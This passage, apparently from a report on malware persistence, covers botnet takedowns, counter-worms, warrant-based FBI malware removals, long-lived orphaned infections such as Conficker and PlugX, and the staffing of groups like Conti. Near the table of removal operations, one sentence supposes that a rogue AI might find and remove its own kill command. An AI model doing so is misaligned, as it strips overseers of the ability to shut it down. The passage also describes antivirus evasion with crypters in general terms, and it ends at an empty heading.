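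Tovar also disabled Cryptolocker, which had to get an encryption key from a server before it could lock a victim's files. It found the server through its own set of generated domain names. Once defenders controlled those names, newly infected machines could not get a key.

Five days after the operation began, CrowdStrike reported that it had isolated more than two million machines. This seems high compared with the roughly 140,000 identifiers that Rossow and colleagues counted in a day in late 2012, although the botnet may have grown, and a count over several days picks up more machines. CrowdStrike called its figure a lower bound but admitted that other researchers' tools and earlier attacks had left a lot of false data in the network.

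### Which networks came back

The old GameOver Zeus network did not recover, but in July 2014 criminals began sending out a modified version of the malware. This version had dropped the peer-to-peer network and relied on generated domain names, and it stayed far smaller than the original.

Kelihos came back repeatedly. In September 2011, Microsoft and Kaspersky sinkholed the first version, which had an estimated 40,000 machines. By March 2012 there was a second version, and Stone-Gross and other researchers counted more than 118,000 machines in it when they took it over. A third version was active later that year. Rossow and colleagues thought the same attack would work again because the protocol had hardly changed.

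The defenders had succeeded in taking the earlier networks away from the operator, who then infected new machines with a modified program. By 2017 Kelihos was in its fifth generation. That year defenders poisoned its peer lists again, and 50,541 infected machines contacted the sinkhole. This time police had also arrested Pyotr Levashov, who was behind Kelihos, Storm and Storm's successor, Waledac, according to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*.

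Kapko reported CrowdStrike's claim that the Sality botnet could not be recovered. The claim is convincing for machines behind firewalls, because nobody can contact them from outside and their peer lists no longer include a real peer. If the sinkholes went offline, these machines would have nothing left to contact, unless an earlier payload had given them another channel.

Super peers are a weaker point in the takedown. They accept any machine that follows the protocol, and the operator may have kept their addresses and presumably still has the signing keys. The operator could introduce new peers to them just as the defenders introduced sinkholes, so the defenders may have to keep monitoring and emptying the super peers' peer lists. The operator would gain little by doing this, because super peers were a minority of the machines still infected.

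The operator could also start again with a new program, as Levashov did. Police announced no arrests, and the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in Russia's Bashkortostan region, was still at large. There were no reports of a return as of autumn 2026, but that was only a few months after the takedown, and Emotet took almost ten months to return.

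## Removing malware from other people's machines

The defenders who isolated Sality's machines left the virus on all of them. Most owners never notice an infection, so someone else may have to delete the malware over the network, which is called remote removal. Anonymous programmers have done this without permission since at least 2003, and police have done it with court backing since 2011.

### Welchia, a worm against a worm

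Blaster, a Windows worm, appeared on 11 August 2003. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had patched nearly four weeks earlier. On 18 August an unknown author released Welchia, also called Nachi, a counter-worm designed to spread by itself and remove Blaster. Welchia broke in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster's file, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. It could also enter through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server software, so the Blaster patch alone did not necessarily keep it out.

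Welchia looked for targets by sending pings, short messages used to check whether a computer is there, and its copies sent enough of them to swamp company networks (Naraine, 2003, *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*). Vincent Weafer of Symantec told Naraine that the traffic was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster.

Welchia's best-documented victim, the US Navy, had not been infected by Blaster. The Navy's antivirus software recognised Blaster, but the Navy was still testing Microsoft's patch when Welchia arrived. Web access on 50,000 PCs slowed almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). Smarter MSP, a trade blog, reports that Welchia also disrupted visa processing at the State Department and forced Air Canada to check in passengers by hand.

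Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm* warned that Welchia also installed the patch improperly, which could leave a computer vulnerable and interfere with the real patch.

Nobody knows how many machines the Welchia worm infected. According to slides presented at NANOG, a forum for network operators, it mostly attacked networks near the infected machine and a limited set of other addresses, so monitors that watched unused addresses would have missed many infections. Its author programmed it to remove itself from 1 January 2004. Van Dussen (2004), in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, estimated that people had cleaned only 20 to 30 percent of the infected machines by then, and that the rest lost the worm when they restarted in the new year. This was one operator's impression, but he also saw traffic return to normal.

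Blaster's activity had begun to fall within eight hours of its release, so a counter-worm written in response could only clean up infected machines. It had to search for them much as Blaster did, and the searching caused most of the counter-worm's damage. Nicholas Weaver (2003), who co-wrote the Code Red study, said on a security mailing list that the Navy's experience should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

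### Vigilantes in routers and cameras

Programmers tried again a decade later on routers and cameras, which rarely run antivirus software and which owners seldom update. In November 2014 a researcher noticed odd processes on his home router, according to SecurityWeek (2015). They belonged to Wifatch, which got into devices with weak passwords, tried to secure them and left messages telling owners to change their passwords and update their software. Silicon UK reported that Symantec watched Wifatch's peer-to-peer network for months without seeing any malicious use.

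Symantec estimated that Wifatch was on tens of thousands of devices. The Christian Science Monitor's *Your Internet router is a security risk. Here's why* gave a figure of more than 100,000 over a year, probably because it was a running total. Wifatch's creators, who called themselves the White Team, eventually published the code. But Wifatch also contained back doors that the White Team could have used for almost anything, according to HotHardware's *Avenger Protector Linux.Wifatch Virus Hacks Your Router, Fends Off Malware Strikes*. The back doors accepted only signed commands, which kept out other criminals but didn't protect owners from the White Team.

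#### Hajime

Hajime appeared at about the same time as Mirai, the botnet that used factory-set passwords to take over cameras and routers. Hajime got in the same way, then blocked four of the ports through which such attacks arrived. Its bots found their updates through BitTorrent's public network, under predictable lookup keys like Storm's. For four months in 2018, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues used these keys to list the machines that offered or requested Hajime's files, and connected to them, as they report in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019). Each bot then sent them its own public key, which identified it better than an internet address would.

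The researchers usually found about 40,000 bots at a time, with a peak of 95,746. Over the four months they collected 10.5 million bot keys, but there were far fewer devices than keys, because a bot made a new key after each reinfection and some updates.

The median Hajime bot lasted about five hours. In a typical 20 minutes, about 2,000 bots appeared and as many disappeared, enough to replace the whole network 3.6 times a day. Herwig and colleagues thought that much of this came from devices that lost Hajime when they restarted and then caught it again, but they could not confirm this from outside. One comparison was evidence against it, because bots lasted longer in Brazil and India than in the United States, although earlier research had found that home routers restart more often in developing countries.

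If restarts were the main cause, Hajime's protection was unreliable, because each restart reopened the ports, and the next worm to find the device could infect it. Suppose Mirai had 100,000 bots, its level in 2017, and Hajime had 40,000. If every bot searched equally fast for the same weakness, Mirai would have reached a restarted device first about 71 percent of the time (100,000/140,000). In March 2018, Hajime's author added a way to survive restarts on the most common type of device.

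Hajime never launched an attack, and its author claimed to be securing devices. But the author could send new software to nearly every bot within about a day. An update in March 2018 added a break-in method from a leaked set of CIA tools. The average number of active bots rose from about 43,000 in the last hour of 24 March to 71,000 in the next hour, and passed 93,000 a day later. Anyone who obtained the author's signing key could have used the network for attacks.

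Herwig and colleagues found no good way to shut Hajime down. BitTorrent's users could have blocked Hajime's lookup keys, but Hajime's author could then have made the bots adopt other people's keys and got those blocked too. Blocking the bots' internet addresses would have cut off uninfected people who shared those addresses.

#### BrickerBot

Janit0r, the pseudonymous creator of BrickerBot, deliberately broke insecure devices. According to the security company Radware, the malware kept a limited number of infected devices and used them to attack others. It logged in with built-in passwords and overwrote the device's storage with random data. Radware's *"BrickerBot" Results In Permanent Denial-of-Service* (2017) counted 1,895 attempts on a single decoy device in four days. That April, the US government's ICS-CERT published an alert, *BrickerBot Permanent Denial-of-Service Attack (Update A)*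 (2017). Owners could usually repair the damage, but not always, according to Slashdot's *BrickerBot Dev Claims Cyber-Attack That Affected Over 60,000 Indian Modems*. Janit0r claimed more than two million victims by April 2017, a number nobody has confirmed.

The sources disagree even about the best-known attack, on two state-owned Indian phone companies in July 2017. Loeb (2017), on an IBM blog, reported more than 60,000 internet outages, while the chairman of BSNL, the larger company, said nearly 2,000 modems were affected, according to domain-b's *BSNL asks internet users to change password after malware attack* (2017). The chairman had reason to minimise the attack, and Janit0r had reason to exaggerate it. The chairman also said that the malware had changed the modems' passwords, which does not match BrickerBot's usual method. Bose, in *Was It "BrickerBot"?*, questioned whether Janit0r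 was responsible.

Whoever did it, thousands of people lost their internet connection because of a default password they had probably never seen. Resetting a modem could restore that password and leave the modem open to another attack.

### Coreflood and Retadup

In April 2011, the US Justice Department sued 13 unnamed defendants over Coreflood, a botnet that stole bank passwords and had infected about two million computers. A federal court in Connecticut let the department replace the botnet's command servers with its own. When an infected machine contacted the new server, the server sent a command that made Coreflood exit. This did not remove the malware, which started again whenever the computer did, so the server had to keep repeating the command. Within about ten days, daily requests from US machines had fallen from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000.

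The command stopped Coreflood but did not delete it. The FBI asked owners for written permission to delete it, and eventually removed the malware from about 19,000 computers belonging to two dozen owners.

In 2019 the antivirus company Avast found a flaw that could be used to remove Retadup, a worm that mined cryptocurrency, mainly on computers in Latin America. A certain reply from the command server would make the malware delete itself. Most of the command servers were in France, so Avast took the idea to the French Gendarmerie, which got a prosecutor's approval and put a replacement server in place that July. The new server cleaned about 850,000 computers without running any new code on them.

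### What a warrant allows

US government lawyers used a civil court order against Coreflood, but most later US removals rest on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. Normally a magistrate judge can only issue a warrant for property in the judge's own district, but a botnet can have machines in all 94 US districts. An amendment that took effect on 1 December 2016 lets one judge authorise remote access to machines in many districts.

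Under the *Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure*, as published by Counsel Stack, agents seeking a warrant must show probable cause for the search and seizure, usually in a sworn statement. The judge must also have authority in a district where activity related to the crime may have occurred. For a botnet, the investigation must concern a violation of the federal law against damaging computers, and the damaged machines must be in at least five districts. The rules also cover computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means.

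A warrant lasts at most 14 days, so long operations need several. Agents must make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt, and they can do this electronically. A judge can delay the notice where a statute allows it. The owner of a home router may never get the notice, because agents may know only the router's internet address and must then rely on the provider to pass on the message.

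The botnet clause allows agents to search, seize and copy, but it does not mention deletion. Prosecutors have treated deletion as a way of seizing the malware, since a warrant can cover property used to commit a crime. The drafting committee's note, published by U.S. Courts (2015), left later cases to decide constitutional questions, such as how precisely a warrant for remote searches must describe its targets. Courts rarely get to decide these questions because owners have little reason to sue over the removal of malware.

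EPIC, a privacy organisation, urged the committee to reject the amendment, arguing that it would authorise unreasonable searches and weaken the tradition of telling people when officers enter their property. The Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* (2016) also covered concerns about searches that damage computers and about agents seeking out sympathetic judges. The second concern is especially relevant to botnets, because agents can choose nearly any district when a network has victims everywhere.

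The power largely stops at the US border. The only foreign places listed in the rule are US diplomatic premises and staff housing, and the botnet clause is written in terms of judicial districts, which exist only in the United States. International law also generally requires a government to get another country's consent before using police powers there. Agents may still reach a foreign computer by accident if its location is hidden.

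### Removal by warrant

In early 2021 hackers broke into thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left web shells, small scripts through which they could send further commands. Many owners removed the scripts, but hundreds of US servers still had them that April. The FBI copied the web shells as evidence, sent each server a command through its web shell to delete the script, and emailed the owners afterwards. This went further than Coreflood, because agents deleted files without asking the owners first. The agents did not patch the servers or look for other malware.

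The largest removal was of Qakbot, which ransomware groups used to get into victims' networks. In August 2023 the FBI redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which instructed infected machines to download an uninstaller. German police had removed Emotet with a similar uninstaller two years earlier. But the people behind Qakbot remained free, and Microsoft saw a new version in phishing emails that December.

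Several other operations targeted routers and similar devices that state hackers were using to hide their attacks:

- **Cyclops Blink (March 2022).** The FBI removed malware only from the firewalls that a Russian military unit used to control the network. Thousands of ordinary bots stayed infected but lost contact with the operators.
- **KV Botnet (December 2023).** Agents deleted malware from old routers used by the Chinese group Volt Typhoon and blocked them from reconnecting to the botnet. Restarting a router undid the block.
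- **Moobot (January 2024).** Criminals had infected the routers, and Russian military hackers had then taken them over. The FBI used the criminals' malware to delete the hackers' files and temporarily blocked remote access to the routers.
- **Raptor Train (September 2024).** The FBI sent commands to disable malware on devices controlled by a Chinese company. The operators fought back with a DDoS attack on the servers the FBI was using, but failed to stop the removal.

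The next operation targeted PlugX, a program that Chinese state hackers had used for spying. By then its operators had abandoned one version, and the French security company Sekoia controlled the address that version contacted for orders. French police and Sekoia worked out how to send the malware's built-in command to delete itself, and the FBI tested the command to make sure it would not harm other files. Starting in August 2024, the FBI obtained nine warrants to use the command on US computers, and the last expired in January 2025.

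Gootloader's operators infected people through hacked websites, often by offering fake legal documents. In November 2026 police cleaned the websites, which stopped the sites from infecting new visitors. The Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) reported removals from over 100 servers, including hacked WordPress sites. Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026) gave Europol's count of 681 cleaned websites. Police had already used this approach in June against SocGholish, which spread through fake browser updates, according to ITPro's *'This operation marked a shift in strategy'* (2026).

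Gootloader had also infected visitors' computers, at least 25,000 since 2018 according to the Justice Department and millions according to the German news site Presse Augsburg. The Shadowserver Foundation worked with internet providers to find and notify the owners.

The numbers from these operations are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Operation | Number | What it counts |
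|---|---:|---|
| Coreflood, 2011 | About 19,000 | Computers cleaned with consent |
| Retadup, 2019 | About 850,000 | Computers cleaned |
| Exchange web shells, 2021 | Hundreds | Servers still infected in April |
| Qakbot, 2023 | Over 700,000 | Infected computers found worldwide |
| KV Botnet and Moobot, 2023–2024 | Hundreds each | Infected routers |
| Raptor Train, 2024 | Over 200,000 | Infected devices worldwide |
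| PlugX, 2025 | About 4,258 | US computers and networks cleaned |
| Gootloader, 2026 | Over 100 | Servers cleaned |

Police could remove several of these programs because they responded to a fixed command or accepted a file from whoever controlled their server. A rogue AI might have no such command, or might find and remove the one it had.

### Should police clean machines without asking?

Removing malware without consent means changing machines that belong to someone else. Owners may want to keep evidence of a break-in, or may run equipment that they don't want strangers to touch. But asking everyone would leave most machines infected. The FBI's consent forms for Coreflood covered about 19,000 computers, while hundreds of thousands were contacting its server. Infected machines also harm other people, as when criminals used machines infected with Gootloader to reach ransomware victims. These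 are good reasons to act without consent when the change is small and someone independent has approved it. Warrants provide that approval, which Welchia's author did not have.

Even a small change could do harm if something goes wrong. If one removal in 10,000 broke a machine (an invented rate), cleaning 700,000 Qakbot computers would break about 70, and police would not know beforehand whether any of them ran something important, such as hospital equipment. Using the malware's own removal command, as with Retadup and PlugX, is probably safer than installing new software, since the command already exists on every infected machine and investigators can test it on captured copies.

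Removing malware cautiously, to avoid damaging machines, makes reinfection more likely. The FBI did not patch the underlying flaw in the Exchange servers, and it made its blocks on the KV routers easy to reverse so that owners could undo any problem. Patching would last longer, but it changes more of the machine and is harder to describe as seizing malware. PlugX could also return from an infected USB stick, as Conficker did. Removal is therefore most useful when police have also cut off the source of new infections.

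The hardest question arises when a government cleans machines in other countries. The Justice Department said that the Qakbot uninstaller went to computers in the United States "and elsewhere". Six other countries took part in the operation, but the botnet had victims in many more, so the uninstaller probably reached some computers without the local government's approval. A government that accepts this practice has a weaker case for objecting when a rival sends "security fixes" to computers on its territory. The owner of a computer could not easily tell a removal tool from spyware, because both arrive through the same back door.

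The PlugX operation avoided much of this problem. The FBI's warrants covered only computers in the United States, although infected machines all over the world were sending requests to the address the operation used. French authorities offered the method to other governments, which could decide whether to use it. But computers stay infected in countries whose governments do nothing.

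## Infections that outlast their authors

An orphaned infection is malware that keeps running or spreading after its operator has lost or abandoned it. For example, computers in many countries still carried an abandoned version of the PlugX malware when the FBI's last warrant against it expired in January 2025.

Malware can outlast its operators if it spreads by itself, the weakness it uses stays open, and owners see no reason to clean their machines. Sality's virus, for example, spread without any effort from its operator. The weakness can be a weak or stolen password, which no patch can fix. Dark Reading (2012) reported Microsoft's finding that Conficker was still spreading, mainly through such passwords, three years after defenders cut it off from its operators. Conficker also turned off Windows Update, so infected machines stopped receiving automatic fixes.

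Professionals can also stop monitoring old infections. In February 2014 Jisc, which runs the network connecting British universities, switched off its own monitoring for Conficker because the system was producing only a handful of alerts a day, the threat was low, and other organisations were still sending in reports (Jisc, 2014).

Adding a term for cleaning to the growth equation used for Code Red shows how such a population can last:

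dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI

Here g is the share of infected machines that lose the malware each hour, and the equation assumes that they can catch it again. Infections level off at I = N(1 − g/b). Suppose each infected machine initially takes over 0.10 others an hour (b) and owners clean 5 percent of infected machines an hour (g); both numbers are invented. Half of the vulnerable machines then stay infected indefinitely. Cleaning 9 percent an hour would still leave a tenth of them infected, and the worm would die out only if owners cleaned at least 10 percent. Patching or replacing machines instead shrinks N, which also lowers b if the worm picks its targets at random.

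### Conficker after six years

The best evidence on how an abandoned botnet declines comes from Conficker, whose author lost contact with most of the infected machines in 2009. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the Conficker Working Group's sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014. Microsoft had released every relevant patch by early 2009, and the author had abandoned the botnet, so the trends in the logs mostly reflected what happened on the victims' side.

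The logs contained only internet addresses, which changed far more often in some countries than in others. German providers typically changed a customer's address every 24 hours, while a Dutch customer could keep one for months. Asghari and colleagues therefore counted addresses per hour and divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers. They also discarded the tenth of weekly values that differed most from neighboring values, because sinkhole failures had caused sudden drops. They left out India and Malaysia, where the data were unreliable, and ended up with 62 countries.

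For each country they fitted a curve in two parts, with the peak at time t_P:

- Before the peak: bots(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))
- After the peak: bots(t) = H e^(−γ(t − t_P))

The first part is the growth curve from the Code Red study, with growth rate r, midpoint t₀ and upper limit K. The second is exponential decay from the peak H, in which the botnet shrinks by a constant percentage each week, set by γ. The curves fitted well, with R² between 0.95 and 1 in every country.

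Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, two years after the patch. No patch or arrest explains the timing, and Asghari and colleagues concluded that the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. At the peak, the median country had one infected address for every 1,000 broadband subscribers, but the figure ranged from one in 10,000 to more than one in 100. Infections then declined slowly, by 37 percent a year in the median country and about 23 percent in the slowest.

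#### The half-life

A botnet's half-life is the time it takes for half the infections to disappear. If the botnet shrinks by a constant percentage, two counts are enough to calculate it:

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(N₀/N₁)

Sinkholes recorded 223 million different IP addresses infected with Conficker in 2009 and 120 million in 2013. If the decay had been steady, the half-life would be 4 × ln 2 / ln(223/120), or about 4.5 years. But Conficker was still growing in 2009, and machines that changed addresses were counted more than once, which inflated both totals.

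The fitted curves give a better estimate of the half-life because they measure the decline only from the peak. The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, so the half-life was 0.693/0.009, or 77 weeks, about a year and a half. SecurityWeek reported at least four million addresses a day in early 2011, and the domain-data company DomainTools reported more than 700,000 about four and a half years later. These counts give a similar half-life of 1.8 years, although the second may not have been a daily count.

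Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study ended. At the median rate of decline, fewer than 4,000 would remain by autumn 2026, and at the rate of the slowest countries, about 44,000. These projections are probably too low, because the longest-infected machines tend to be the ones owners are least likely to clean or replace. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reported that Trend Micro counted more than 2.5 million infections in 2017, but that is a running total for the year, so it does not mean the botnet had grown since 2014.

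#### What the national programmes achieved

By late 2011 six of the countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes to clean up botnets. These programmes typically collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers, and helped customers remove the malware. Conficker did not decline faster in these countries than in the rest, contrary to what Asghari and colleagues expected. The difference in decay rates was no larger than chance would often produce (p = 0.54).

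"Post-Mortem of a Zombie: Conficker Cleanup After Six Years" found that most infected machines were on home internet providers' networks, so national anti-botnet programmes probably didn't miss the worm because they worked with providers. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had sent the Conficker data to the providers, who may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers said they did warn customers, but some customers ignored repeated notices and others soon caught the worm again.

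With so few programmes to compare, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Staff at the German centre also said that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. In the Netherlands, home providers' share of infected machines fell from 72 to 37 percent between 2010 and 2013, so something there worked better than elsewhere. The study is good evidence that the programmes had no large benefit, but weaker evidence that they had none at all.

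Conficker infections peaked higher in countries where more people used Windows XP or Vista, which it could infect. After adjusting for that, software piracy and the general level of computer development explained 78 percent of the remaining variation between countries' peaks. Countries with high piracy rates had 5.5 times as many infections per XP or Vista user as countries with low rates, other things being equal. Users of pirated Windows often turned off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable their copy.

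### Buying a botnet for seven dollars

Conficker's bots accepted only signed updates. PlugX, which Chinese state hackers had used since at least 2008, had no such protection in the version that became a worm. Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the security company Sekoia took it over in September 2023.

In 2020 the hacking group Mustang Panda modified the PlugX malware to spread by USB drive, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. An infected drive shows the user a shortcut. Clicking on it runs PlugX and opens a hidden folder containing the user's files, so everything looks normal. PlugX then copies itself to the computer, infects other drives plugged into it, and copies certain files from the computer to a hidden folder on those drives. This lets it carry files out of networks with no internet connection.

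The worm fetched commands from a fixed internet address that its operators no longer used. In *Unplugging PlugX*, Aimé and Meslay (2024) describe obtaining the address for $7 and putting their own server there. They had expected a few thousand victims, but the server soon received about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months it logged more than 2.5 million different addresses in over 170 countries. Between 90,000 and 100,000 addresses appeared each day, and Aimé and Meslay called it "essentially a small botnet". About 15 countries, led by Nigeria, India and Iran, accounted for more than 80 percent of the infections.

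PlugX encrypted its traffic with a key in two parts. One was in the malware itself, where analysts could read it, and the server supplied the other. Whoever held the address could therefore issue commands. Aimé and Meslay worked out two ways to use this for cleaning:

- **The built-in delete command.** A single reply, identical for every machine, made PlugX remove itself from the computer. Infected USB drives stayed infected.
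- **A cleaning program.** Six replies installed and ran a program that also cleaned any infected drive plugged in at the time. It rearranged the owner's folders and deleted the files PlugX had collected, so it was much more intrusive.

Sekoia let each country's police or computer emergency team decide whether to clean infected computers, because it did not want legal responsibility for changing computers around the world. Each country that agreed gave Sekoia a list of networks to clean, because some computers connect to the internet through another country. For three months, the server answered requests from those networks with a removal command.

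Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reported that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in cleaning them, and ten did so. According to The Hacker News (2024), the ten countries' campaigns sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 IP addresses, about 6 percent of the number that had contacted the server on a typical day. Sekoia explained that the most infected countries had not asked for cleaning and that some of the ten had limited it to particular networks. Each address received about 11 messages on average, possibly because several computers shared an address or because drives reinfected computers that the delete command had already cleaned.

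### Mozi after its kill switch

Mozi, a worm that first appeared in 2019, infects routers, video recorders and other devices. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that removed Mozi from devices and took its place. But *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier studies found averages of about 17,000 in 2022 and 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019.

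The median Mozi infection lasted about ten hours and the mean about two days, so keeping the number of infected devices steady took several thousand new infections every day, including reinfections of devices that had lost it. This is closer to the steady state in the equation than to Conficker's decline.

Mozi's peer network also had a core of long-lasting devices. Nearly 97 percent of devices had at some point listed at least one of 710 frequently named peers. Mohammed and colleagues suggested that removing these 710 peers could seriously damage the network. That would make sending orders harder but might not stop the infections, because each device sends the malware directly to its next victim.

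### What an orphaned infection can do

An infection with no operator cannot change its methods. Mohammed and colleagues saw the same five variants of Mozi throughout their study, and the newest flaw it attacked dated from 2022. Such an infection also cannot earn money in new ways, because nobody is left to install another payload or sell access to the machines.

Malware can still do harm after its operators abandon it. PlugX still copies files to USB drives, where anyone who finds the drive could read them. A machine that still has Conficker is likely to be vulnerable to other malware. In late 2014, 15 percent of the IP addresses infected with GameOver Zeus also appeared in Conficker's sinkhole logs. Shared and changing addresses could distort that figure, but the overlap was still 6 percent when Asghari and colleagues compared the logs day by day.

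The main danger is that someone else will take control of the infected machines. Sekoia used PlugX's old address to count and clean machines, but a criminal with the same $7 could have installed ransomware on them. SecurityWeek reported that anyone able to intercept the traffic could also have sent commands. Mozi's original authors may be able to regain control too. Its bots still pass on the old orders, and the two most common are to report to a web address that is offline but still registered.

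### Cleaning or replacement

Orphaned botnets could end because people clean the infected machines or because owners replace them as they wear out. Asghari and colleagues tested whether replacement explained Conficker's decline by comparing it with the falling market share of Windows XP and Vista from 2011 to 2013. The two declines were only weakly correlated (0.26), and in many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows. The researchers inferred that owners of infected machines were less likely than average to upgrade.

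However, an old system's market share also falls when people buy additional computers and keep the old ones, so it may exaggerate how quickly old machines disappeared. The data show that cleaning and replacement together were slow, but cannot separate the two, because both reduce the number of infections and reinfection raises it again. Finland has warned owners through their internet providers since 2005 and has had consistently low infection rates, so persistent cleaning may work.

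Newly connected devices may even add to Mozi infections. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider rose from 4 to 1,014. Mohammed and colleagues ruled out changing addresses as the main cause and suspected that people had connected old, insecure devices to the network.

Some of the hardest machines to clean or replace are in factories and power plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) examined a Conficker infection at the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany in 2016, seven years after the worm's author lost most of the botnet. Lesley Carhart and Jan Hoff, who investigate such infections for the industrial security company Dragos, write in *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (2026) that some malware has persisted in industrial networks for decades. Carhart's blog post *We Wrote an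 Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) says that companies often discover 10 to 70 different worms when they first monitor these networks.

The infected computers are often too old to run current antivirus software. Carhart has seen botched clean-ups that almost put companies out of business. Replacing such machines may be the only safe way to end the infection, but their owners cannot shut them down soon because production depends on them.

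## The people who keep malware running

An infection can run for years after its operators are gone, but a botnet that criminals still use to make money usually takes daily work. Someone has to pay for the servers, disguise the malware again when antivirus programs start detecting it, answer customers and move the money. According to *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how criminals use AI, administrative and organisational skills matter more than coding to the success of criminal services.

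### Conti's payroll

The Conti ransomware group, which got into victims' networks through Emotet and TrickBot, announced its support for the Russian government on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine. Two days later a Ukrainian security researcher began publishing the group's internal chats. In March another anonymous account began publishing the internal chats of TrickBot, which shared some members with Conti.

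Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023), in *Money Over Morals*, analysed 168,624 Conti messages from 463 user names over 20 months. In one of them a manager called Mango listed staff and monthly salaries for the boss, Stern:

| Team | People | Monthly salaries | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | $1,874 |
| Reverse engineering | 16 | $23,347 | $1,459 |
| Research | 6 | $12,500 | $2,083 |
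| Gathering information on targets | 4 | $9,000 | $2,250 |
| New team (one person yet to start) | 3 | $4,000 | $1,333 |

Average pay across all 81 people was about $1,800 a month, which fits other accounts of the leaks. Krebs on Security (2022) reported that most Conti employees earned $1,000 to $2,000, and Cyjax's *Who is Trickbot?* (2022) found that most TrickBot developers started at around $2,000. When Conti advertised jobs at that salary on criminal forums, commenters accused it of recruiting "galley slaves".

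The total number of people who worked for Conti is less certain. Krebs on Security gave 62 employees in mid-July 2021 and 87 by the end of the month, but README's *Inside the Conti leaks rattling the cybercrime underground* described the 62 as one of five or six teams. The payments fit README's account better. Gray and colleagues traced $21.9 million to addresses that staff had given for their salaries, about seven times what Mango's payroll would have cost over the 20 months. However, some of that went to a few well-paid leaders, one of whom received $1.2 million, and the addresses may also have received money from other sources.

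Salaries made up at least 70 percent of the $31.2 million in expenses that the researchers found. The real share may be lower, because staff asked for their pay in the chats, while Conti could have arranged purchases of servers or software elsewhere. The researchers also traced $77.9 million in ransoms to Conti, much of which went to affiliates, partners who carried out attacks for a share of the ransom.

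### What the staff did all day

Much of the work went into hiding the malware from antivirus programs. Windows Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, received a new list of known malware about every four hours. Bentley, who managed Conti's testing, told a new employee that they had to retest the group's files after each update, which comes to more than 2,000 rounds a year. Conti staggered its five-day weeks so that someone was always on duty. If shifts lasted eight hours, covering one job around the clock would take at least five people.

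When a test failed, other employees disguised the file again with a crypter, a program that encrypts or rearranges malware so that scanners miss it. The TrickBot group's chat for crypter developers had about 20 members, each working on a different crypter. They tested the results on servers running various antivirus products. Security companies would not sell to Conti, so at least once the group paid a middleman extra to buy their products, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech Start-Up* (2022).

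Conti's administrators spent their time renting servers, registering domains and asking for money to renew them. In November 2021 one wrote that the fund was empty, with four new servers, three VPN subscriptions and 22 renewals to pay for. A year earlier the same person had forgotten to pay for a domain and thought the group had probably lost the bots that depended on it. Krebs on Security reported that messages about overdue bills appeared several times a week, and that Conti repeatedly lost control of bots through simple mistakes.

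Conti was always recruiting because people kept leaving over the low pay and repetitive work. It bought software that gave it unauthorised access to the CVs on a Russian job site. Some recruits did not know they were working for criminals. A manager told the programmer who had probably written TrickBot's server software that the software was for analysing advertising. Stern explained in another chat that Conti offered a raise to employees who worked out the truth, and that most stayed.

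Other staff researched victims' finances and negotiated ransoms, for a commission of 0.5 to 1 percent. Smaller criminal services also had to handle customers and payments. One seller of DDoS attacks told researchers that his group spread customers' payments over many PayPal accounts, so that none received a suspicious amount, and withdrew the money through gift cards bought in supermarkets.

### Boredom and burnout

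Collier, Clayton and colleagues (2020) interviewed that seller for *Cybercrime is (often) boring*. They held eleven interviews with people who ran booters, websites that sell DDoS attacks, and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels.

The interviewees spent most of their time on maintenance. Booters need servers, and hosting companies keep shutting them down. Many also need fresh lists of badly configured machines that can multiply the traffic of an attack. One former provider, who had to scan for these machines and filter the results every few hours, lost all motivation after almost a year and quit. Someone in a chat channel had deleted a Mirai botnet out of boredom. Other hackers admired technical skill, so they gave the administrators little respect and noticed them only when something broke.

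Few competent people wanted to manage servers, so a booter could quickly lose its customers when its manager left. Collier and colleagues concluded that police should make this work more tedious. Persuading a hosting company to close a site does this even if the site reappears elsewhere, because someone has to set it up again each time.

Eleven interviews with volunteers are limited evidence about cybercrime in general, and the effect of boredom probably depends on the size of the group. Conti's staff complained of going days without sleep and of managers who ignored requests for time off. Many left, but Conti had a recruitment department to replace them, which a booter run by two or three friends lacks.

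### Disrupting the work

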